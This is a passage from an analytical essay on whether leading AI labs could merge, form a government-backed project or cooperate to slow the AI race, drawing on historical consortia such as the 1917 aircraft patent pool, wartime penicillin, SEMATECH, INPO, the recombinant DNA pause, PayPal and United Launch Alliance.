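A merged lab could also use scarce specialists better. Two labs now employ separate teams to test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. After a merger, one team could do most of that work, and the other could study problems that neither lab has time for. But managers could just as easily cut the second team to save money. The benefit also depends on which lab's safety rules the merged lab keeps, because if it adopted the looser set, it would be less careful than the stricter lab was before the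 merger.

It is unclear whether one merged lab would be less prone to accidents than two separate ones. Suppose each of two labs independently has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is 19%, so a single lab with the same 10% risk would be much safer. But separate labs can check each other. If each lab's reviewers miss 20% of dangerous flaws, and the two sets of reviewers make unrelated mistakes, only 4% of flaws get past both. After a merger, the reviewers would share methods and managers, and the combined team might miss close to 20%. A theft would also be worse, since one break-in could expose everything that both labs knew.

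A merger would also weaken outside pressure. Researchers who thought their employer was reckless would have one fewer lab to move to, and customers would have less choice. The merged lab's leaders would have more power over a technology that governments already struggle to supervise. Altman's first principle in 2026 was to resist concentrating power in the hands of a few, which would be hard to reconcile with a merger of the leading labs.

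A merger might not reduce the number of competitors for long, because AI researchers who disagree with their managers often start new companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence after leaving OpenAI in 2024. A merger of OpenAI and Anthropic would put many people back in a company they had chosen to leave.

In the contest with one prize, if two of the three firms merge and a new, equally strong rival appears, there are three firms again, and the merged firm expects only 1/9 of the prize, half of what the partners together expected before. Merging benefits the partners only if the chance of such a rival is below 20%. New labs now need far more money for chips than Anthropic did in 2021, which makes an equal rival less likely, but investors have been willing to give well-known researchers billions of dollars.

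### A single government-backed project

Some people would combine the labs by law or public funding instead of waiting for them to merge, though their aims are very different. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project so that the United States would reach AGI first. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed that several countries run one secure, safety-focused laboratory together and prohibit everyone else from developing the most advanced AI.

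A government could solve two problems that make voluntary mergers fail. It could require every domestic lab to merge, so none could profit by staying out, and it could stop people who left from starting a rival. It would also have more reason than a company to consider harm to the public, although officials who feared losing to another country might still accept too much risk.

The contest model suggests why a national project might not help a country win. Suppose three American labs and one Chinese lab are equally strong. An American lab wins three times in four. If the American labs become one project that is no stronger than each of them was, it wins only half the time, and the Chinese lab increases its spending from 19% of the prize to 25%. Total spending still falls, from 75% of the prize to 50%. The American project would have to be much stronger than a single lab to win as often as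 the three labs did, which might happen if it pooled their chips and discoveries.

Foreign governments might also try to stop the project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a Manhattan Project for AI would alarm China and could provoke it to sabotage the work or speed up its own. The project would be hard to keep secret because satellites can see the huge data centres it would need. MAGIC is meant to avoid this danger by including other countries, but it would work only if they agreed to a worldwide ban and allowed inspectors to enforce it, which is much more than governments have agreed to so far.

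Hadshar and Davidson, in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), worry more about power inside the country that succeeds. They accept that one project would end the race between Western companies, but think it could intensify the race with China, so the overall effect on speed is unclear. A single project might have better security but would also attract more determined spies. Their main objection is that it would remove the check that several companies can place on each other's power and the government's. They therefore lean against merging all Western efforts and would rather improve the safety and security of several competing projects.

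## What do past consortia and mergers between technology rivals show?

Rival companies have often pooled patents, research or inspectors, and some have combined whole businesses, but they have rarely done so to slow down. In seven well-known American cases between 1917 and 2006, most of the rivals wanted to make something faster or more cheaply. Only nuclear operators and molecular biologists came together mainly for safety. The biologists paused some of their work, but nobody was yet selling anything that depended on it.

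### The aircraft patent pool of 1917

Before the First World War, competing American aircraft makers fought over who owned the basic method of keeping a plane level. The Wright brothers had patented a system that twisted the wings, and Glenn Curtiss built planes with hinged flaps instead. The Wrights sued him in 1909 and won in 1914, but Curtiss changed his design slightly and the litigation had to start again. *Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement* (Bittlingmayer, 1988) describes how the Wrights' successor company, Wright-Martin, then demanded $1,000 per plane and threatened to sue almost every manufacturer. Some manufacturers became reluctant to accept military contracts.

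The United States was about to enter the war, so in January 1917 the secretaries of war and the navy asked for a settlement. The government offered the companies large orders and threatened to take over their patents if they refused to settle, according to *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*. Wright-Martin gave in when Congress passed a law that made the threat real.

In July 1917 the companies formed the Manufacturers Aircraft Association, whose members could use each other's patents on aircraft structures. Members paid $200 for each plane they built, of which $135 went to Wright-Martin, $40 to Curtiss and $25 to the association. Wright-Martin and Curtiss could each collect up to $2 million. New patents were free to members unless a board of three arbitrators decided that one was a major advance. Members brought 159 claims to the board between 1929 and 1935, and it rejected 87 and granted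 51. Members couldn't appeal to the courts, and a company that quit had to leave its existing patents in the pool.

The pool ended the patent fight and lasted until 1975, but critics soon accused its members of running an "Air Trust", as *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma* recounts. By one count, the pool had faced at least twenty investigations by 1935. The Justice Department sued in 1972, arguing that members did less research because their rivals could use the results. Bittlingmayer doubts that this effect was large. Members still competed hard to sell new models, and Douglas' share of the American airline fleet fell from 93% in 1944 to 27% in 1965. Between 1968 and 1972, the pool received only 7.8% of new aerospace patents.

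Historians also disagree about whether the government needed to step in. Katznelson and Howells (2015), in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up*, argue that patents never held the industry back and that officials invented the story. According to Oxford University Press' *How the US government invented and exploited the “patent troll” hold-up myth* (2014), the Wrights never stopped Curtiss from building planes, and after 1917 patenting declined and aircraft sales barely grew for a decade. But the end of the war could explain the weak sales. Levy, a former patent lawyer for a computer-industry association, points to newspaper reports from 1914 that the Wrights' court victory had brought American aviation to a halt. The historian Tom Crouch, quoted in Conversable Economist (2015), finds little solid evidence that the lawsuits did serious harm. If Crouch is right, the pool may have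 done more to lower the government's costs than to rescue the industry.

In 1973 the antitrust lawyer Donald Baker called the pool "a sort of insurance arrangement against being out innovated by others". He meant this as a criticism, but people who worry about an AI race might see it as an advantage, since complete openness slowed the race in Gan's model.

### Penicillin in wartime

In early 1941, scientists at Oxford University gave penicillin to a policeman with a severe infection. He improved within days, then died when the supply ran out. British factories were busy with the war, so the team's leader, Howard Florey, went to the United States that summer to find companies that could produce more.

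American drug companies hesitated to make penicillin because nobody could get a strong patent on a known molecule, and factories that grew it from mould would lose their value if chemists learned to synthesize it. A federal committee on medical research brought Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle together in October 1941 and again in December, ten days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. At the second meeting, a government laboratory reported that it could greatly increase the yield by adding corn-steep liquor, a by-product of corn processing. According to the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*, this persuaded the head of Merck that industry could produce the drug.

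The companies agreed to continue their research separately and report their progress to the committee, which could share a company's results only with that company's permission. In February 1942, Merck and Squibb made a closer agreement with each other, and Pfizer joined them in September. Gross and Sampat (2022) write in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* that the committee negotiated antitrust waivers for the companies, and that the companies at first paid for the production work themselves.

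The government took more control in 1943. The War Production Board considered more than 175 companies and chose 21. It gave them priority for scarce building materials and decided who received the penicillin. American output rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to more than 6.8 trillion in 1945. At about a million units per patient, that was enough for 21,000 people in 1943 and 6.8 million in 1945. The price of 100,000 units fell from $20 in 1943 to less than 10 cents in 1949. Companies competed fiercely after the war and made little profit on the drug, according to a court decision published on Justia.

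Sharing research was only one reason for this success. Bud (2011) argues in *Innovators, deep fermentation and antibiotics* that historians have overlooked what companies already knew about fermentation from making products such as citric acid. The wartime programme to make penicillin artificially also had government backing and arrangements for sharing information, but failed. Gross and Sampat attribute this partly to unexpected scientific difficulties and partly to poor communication between British and American researchers. Cooperation helped most where the companies had a method that worked and needed to scale it up. Researchers don't yet have such a method for aligning a superintelligent AI system.

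### SEMATECH and the Japanese chipmakers

American chipmakers were losing ground to Japanese companies in the 1980s. In 1987 a scientific panel warned the Pentagon that this might threaten national security. Fourteen American companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, then formed SEMATECH, a consortium to improve chip manufacturing. The Defense Department paid half of its $200 million annual budget. Members contributed to common projects but kept competing on their own research and products. They turned away the Japanese company NEC, although it had a factory in the United States.

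Membership in SEMATECH was voluntary, and three companies left in 1992. The consortium changed direction several times in its early years before settling on work with the suppliers of chipmaking equipment. Federal funding ended by mutual agreement in 1996. The remaining members then paid more than before, which suggests they found the work useful.

American chipmakers recovered in the 1990s, but economists disagree about what SEMATECH contributed. In *High-tech R&D subsidies*, Irwin and Klenow (1996) found weak statistical evidence that membership slightly reduced companies' research spending. They concluded that SEMATECH mainly saved members from duplicating each other's work. If 14 companies each planned the same $10 million project, doing it once and sharing the results would cut their total spending from $140 million to $10 million with no loss of research.

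Flamm and Wang object in *SEMATECH Revisited* that shared research can also make new projects worthwhile. Suppose two companies each need $60 million of basic research and $50 million of product development to earn $100 million. Neither will start alone, because the project would cost it $110 million. If they split the basic research, each pays $80 million, so both go ahead and their combined spending rises from nothing to $160 million. A change in spending therefore can't show by itself whether a consortium led to more research or less. The same problem would arise with AI safety budgets, which could fall because labs share tests or because they skip them.

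Some of SEMATECH's benefits may have gone to companies that paid nothing. Flamm and Wang describe a study in which the consortium's technical announcements raised the share prices of members that both made and used chips, but had little effect on members that only made them. Companies outside the consortium seemed to gain a little too. If AI labs shared safety research this widely, the public would benefit, but each lab would have a reason to let the others pay for it.

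### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Most of the companies that ran American nuclear plants had a local monopoly on electricity, so they were not rivals in the way AI labs are. A company could teach another how to avoid accidents without losing customers, and a second accident anywhere could have turned the public against every plant.

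That year the companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. A panel appointed by President Carter had recommended it, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The commentator Devanney gives more credit to insurance. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than a plant's own insurance covers, the operators of all the other plants must help pay. Three Mile Island made the companies realize they were insuring each other.

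The companies pay for INPO, which sends teams of experienced operators to inspect every plant. Membership is voluntary in theory, but Devanney writes that a plant outside INPO would be nearly impossible to insure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can also shut a plant down. It did so in 1987 at Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had already criticized the plant, but the managers had not fixed its problems.

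In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees regards this self-regulation as a surprising success, and no American commercial reactor has melted down since. But the government also tightened its own rules and inspections after the accident, as *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* describes, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from INPO. When a presidential commission considered a similar body for oil drilling in 2010, its co-chairman said the new body should add to strong federal regulation, not replace it.

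Better practice also earned back its cost. American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% in 2002, partly because they broke down less often. AI labs have a similar incentive to make models reliable, but not to prevent harms that fall mostly on outsiders.

Shared insurance could give AI labs a financial reason to inspect one another, but without good inspections it might also make them more careless. Suppose five equal labs agree to split the cost of any accident, and one of them causes $10 billion of damage. Each pays $2 billion, so every lab has a strong reason to check how careful the others are. But each lab also pays only a fifth of the damage it causes, which weakens its own reason to be careful.

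### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. They were competing to make discoveries, and some already saw commercial possibilities, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025). They also worried that a modified microbe might escape and spread cancer genes or antibiotic resistance.

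In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg met a small group of leading scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In July they published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments until an international conference could assess the danger. According to Time's *Doomsday*, the pause covered work with animal tumour viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Other work on recombinant DNA could continue.

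Nobody could enforce the pause, and many scientists protested. But every researcher observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The conference met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and decided that most of the work should resume under strict precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these precautions into guidelines in 1976, and scientists who ignored them could lose their grants.

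The pause lasted only about seven months and affected a small field in which most scientists knew each other. They wanted their colleagues' respect and would have struggled to publish a forbidden experiment. They also had no sales to lose, because Genentech, the first company built around the new technique, was not founded until 1976. Commercial pressure would have been much greater a few years later.

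The outbreaks that scientists feared never happened, and the NIH soon began to relax its rules. This could mean that the precautions worked, or that the experiments had never been very dangerous. The organizers had little data to tell them which was more likely, and some prominent participants opposed restrictions at the time. But a short pause on a few experiments was a way to find out more without delaying much research.

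### X.com and Confinity

The companies that became PayPal merged because they were running out of money. In early 2000, Musk's company X.com and Confinity, co-founded by Peter Thiel, were competing to sign up users for online payments. X.com paid new customers $20 each, plus $10 for every friend they referred. A founder of Confinity recalled in a talk published by STVP (2024) that his company had $15 million in the bank, had no revenue, and was spending about $10 million a month, which left it roughly six weeks.

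The two companies agreed to merge as equals in March 2000, just as internet share prices began to collapse. They no longer had to outspend each other for the same customers, as rivals do in the contest model described earlier. But according to the founder, the company was determined not to slow down. The merger allowed it to keep growing.

A merger doesn't need an outside enforcer, because the owners can settle disputes through the board. The disputes were severe after X.com and Confinity merged. Sequoia Capital's *PayPal* describes "chaos and tension", and Max Levchin, a co-founder of Confinity, now advises against mergers of equals. The board soon removed Musk as chief executive, according to Fortune (2023). eBay bought the merged company for $1.5 billion in 2002, according to Wikipedia's *X.com*.

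The sale price suggests that the merger worked for the owners, though nobody can know how either company would have done alone. The merger is a less encouraging model for Anthropic and OpenAI, because X.com and Confinity fought over who should lead even though they were young companies with no public mission to protect.

### United Launch Alliance

Boeing and Lockheed Martin once competed to launch military satellites for the US government. Boeing had the Delta IV rocket and Lockheed the Atlas V, but there were too few launches to keep two operations busy. In May 2005 the companies announced a joint venture, United Launch Alliance (ULA), which would build and launch both rockets. Lockheed Martin's *FTC gives clearance to United Launch Alliance* (2006) describes the venture's purpose as lowering costs.

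The FTC concluded that the Boeing/Lockheed joint venture would "cause significant anticompetitive harm", IndustryWeek reported. But the Defense Department, the main customer, wanted the deal. Officials accepted that prices might rise, but thought a single team with two kinds of rocket would give the military more reliable access to space, according to FlightGlobal's *DoD gives go-ahead to Boeing/Lockheed joint venture*. If one rocket had a fault, the military could still use the other.

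The FTC approved the venture in October 2006 with conditions. ULA had to work on equal terms with every company that made government satellites (FTC, 2006). Boeing, Lockheed and ULA also had to protect confidential information from other companies. But the FTC did not try to restore competition between Boeing and Lockheed, because the Defense Department had decided that the venture's benefits to national security were more important than that competition.

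SpaceX, which had not yet put a rocket into orbit, objected that the venture would end any chance of competition between Boeing and Lockheed (SpaceX, 2006), and it was largely right. ULA launched almost all major military satellites until the Air Force approved SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket for such missions in 2015. The next year, the Air Force said that SpaceX had undercut ULA's prices by about 40%. Part of that difference came from SpaceX's cheaper rocket, so it is only a rough guide to what the loss of competition had cost.

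ULA completed its first 100 launches without losing a satellite, partly because the Defense Department cared so much about reliability and paid for it. If two AI labs merged, their customers might not be as demanding about preventing harm to other people.

### Who could make the rivals comply?

The table compares the seven cases.

| Case | Main purpose | Who could make the rivals comply | Effect on the pace of the technology |
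|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft patents | Cheap access to patents | The government, as main buyer and with the power to take over patents | Disputed |
| Penicillin | More of the drug, sooner | The government, through scarce materials and control of the supply | Faster |
| SEMATECH | Better manufacturing | Nobody, though the government paid half the cost until 1996 | Probably faster, but economists dispute the effect on research |
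| INPO | Safety | The NRC and insurers | No agreed limit |
| Recombinant DNA | Safety | Nobody during the pause; research funders afterwards | Some experiments stopped for about seven months |
| X.com and Confinity | Survival | The merged company's board | The merged company could keep growing |
| ULA | Lower cost and reliable launches | The Defense Department and the FTC | No agreed limit |

In most of these cases, cooperation quickly gave each company something it wanted, such as military orders, lower research costs or cash, so the companies had a reason to join even if they didn't trust each other. An AI company that agrees to slow down, by contrast, loses revenue immediately, and the main benefit is avoiding a disaster that might never have happened.

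None of the seven groups slowed a lucrative technology, with or without an outside enforcer. The biologists came closest, but their technology had not yet earned any money. The carmakers that the Justice Department sued in 1969 allegedly worked together to delay pollution controls for years, but those controls cost them money, and they continued to sell as many cars as they could.

Having an enforcer doesn't guarantee safety either, because the enforcer may want speed. The American government brought aircraft makers and drug companies together to increase wartime production, and it supported SEMATECH to keep up with Japan. A government that sees AI mainly as a contest with China might use the same powers to make labs work together to develop AI faster. The FAA's handling of the 737 MAX also shows that a safety regulator can give in to the company it oversees.

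### What is different about AI

AI development moves much faster than most of these technologies did. A seven-month pause was short for biologists, but OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra. SEMATECH took several years to settle on a direction. If a consortium of AI labs took that long to agree on a test, the test would probably be obsolete by then. An existing body with permanent staff, such as INPO, could respond faster than a new committee formed for each danger.

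Secrecy is also a greater obstacle for AI labs. A nuclear plant is a large, fixed building, and its owner has little reason to hide operating methods from distant plants. Biologists wanted to publish their experiments. AI labs compete on private methods and unreleased models, so an evaluator who visits several labs could carry valuable secrets between them. Information rules like those in the ULA order could partly solve this problem. Evaluators could report whether a lab had kept its commitments without revealing how its models worked, and a regulator could punish leaks.

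Far more money is also at stake now. eBay bought PayPal for less than a thousandth of Anthropic's value after its first day of trading. SEMATECH's annual budget was little more than one day of Anthropic's revenue at the rate reported for July 2026. A subsidy of that size could pay for shared safety tests, but it would not persuade a leading lab to give up six months of sales. The penalties for breaking an agreement would also have to be much larger.

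The government had unusual power over aircraft makers and rocket companies because it bought most of what they sold. But Anthropic and OpenAI earn most of their money from businesses and consumers. A government contract could still help a smaller lab, but it wouldn't make a large one slow down. The US government has other powers over labs, as Anthropic found in 2026 when it had to withdraw two models. Officials also control exports of the chips that labs need, and could require labs to accept safety inspections in order to get them.

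Foreign competition led companies to cooperate in SEMATECH, but their aim was greater speed. American nuclear operators could accept strict inspections without losing customers to plants in Japan or France, because their customers couldn't buy electricity from those plants. AI customers, however, can switch to a Chinese model within minutes. Even so, rivalry between countries doesn't rule out shared inspection. In 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster had shown them the danger, nuclear operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which arranges visits to members' plants.

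Some of these arrangements could still work for AI. The penicillin companies kept their research separate and passed selected results through a neutral committee. The Frontier Model Forum already lets labs exchange some warnings in a similar way, but it has no government body that can see everything and ask a lab to share more. Such a body could also notice when two labs had found different parts of the same problem.

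The biologists' pause is a more practical model than a general promise to slow down. Berg's group named the experiments to stop and planned a conference to decide what to do next. AI labs could similarly stop one activity, such as using their newest models to automate research, until a fixed date. The government would need to have a rule ready by then, because companies with investors and suppliers to pay are unlikely to observe a voluntary pause for long. Even this limited agreement could be legally risky without an exemption from competition law.

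### The consortia that people forget

Successful consortia are studied more than failed ones because they last for years, while many failures end before they produce anything to study. In 1989 seven American companies, including IBM and Intel, planned a joint company called U.S. Memories to make memory chips. The plan collapsed in January 1990 because too few computer makers would invest. U.S. Memories is far less well known than SEMATECH, although both were in the same industry and faced the same Japanese competition.

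The historical record can badly overstate how often consortia succeed if historians write about successes more often than failures. Suppose rivals try to form 100 consortia and 20 succeed. If historians write about 15 of the successes and five of the failures, readers will see a success rate of 75% instead of the true 20%. Good studies are rare even for famous cases. Flamm and Wang knew of only three earlier studies of SEMATECH with any claim to rigour.

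Failed attempts at cooperation are easily forgotten, which makes it more likely that these seven cases exaggerate how well rivals cooperate. They are less likely to leave out a successful slowdown, because a group that voluntarily held back a profitable technology for safety would probably have attracted attention. But some slowdowns may have stayed secret, since such agreements between competitors would often have been illegal and the companies would have had good reason not to keep records.
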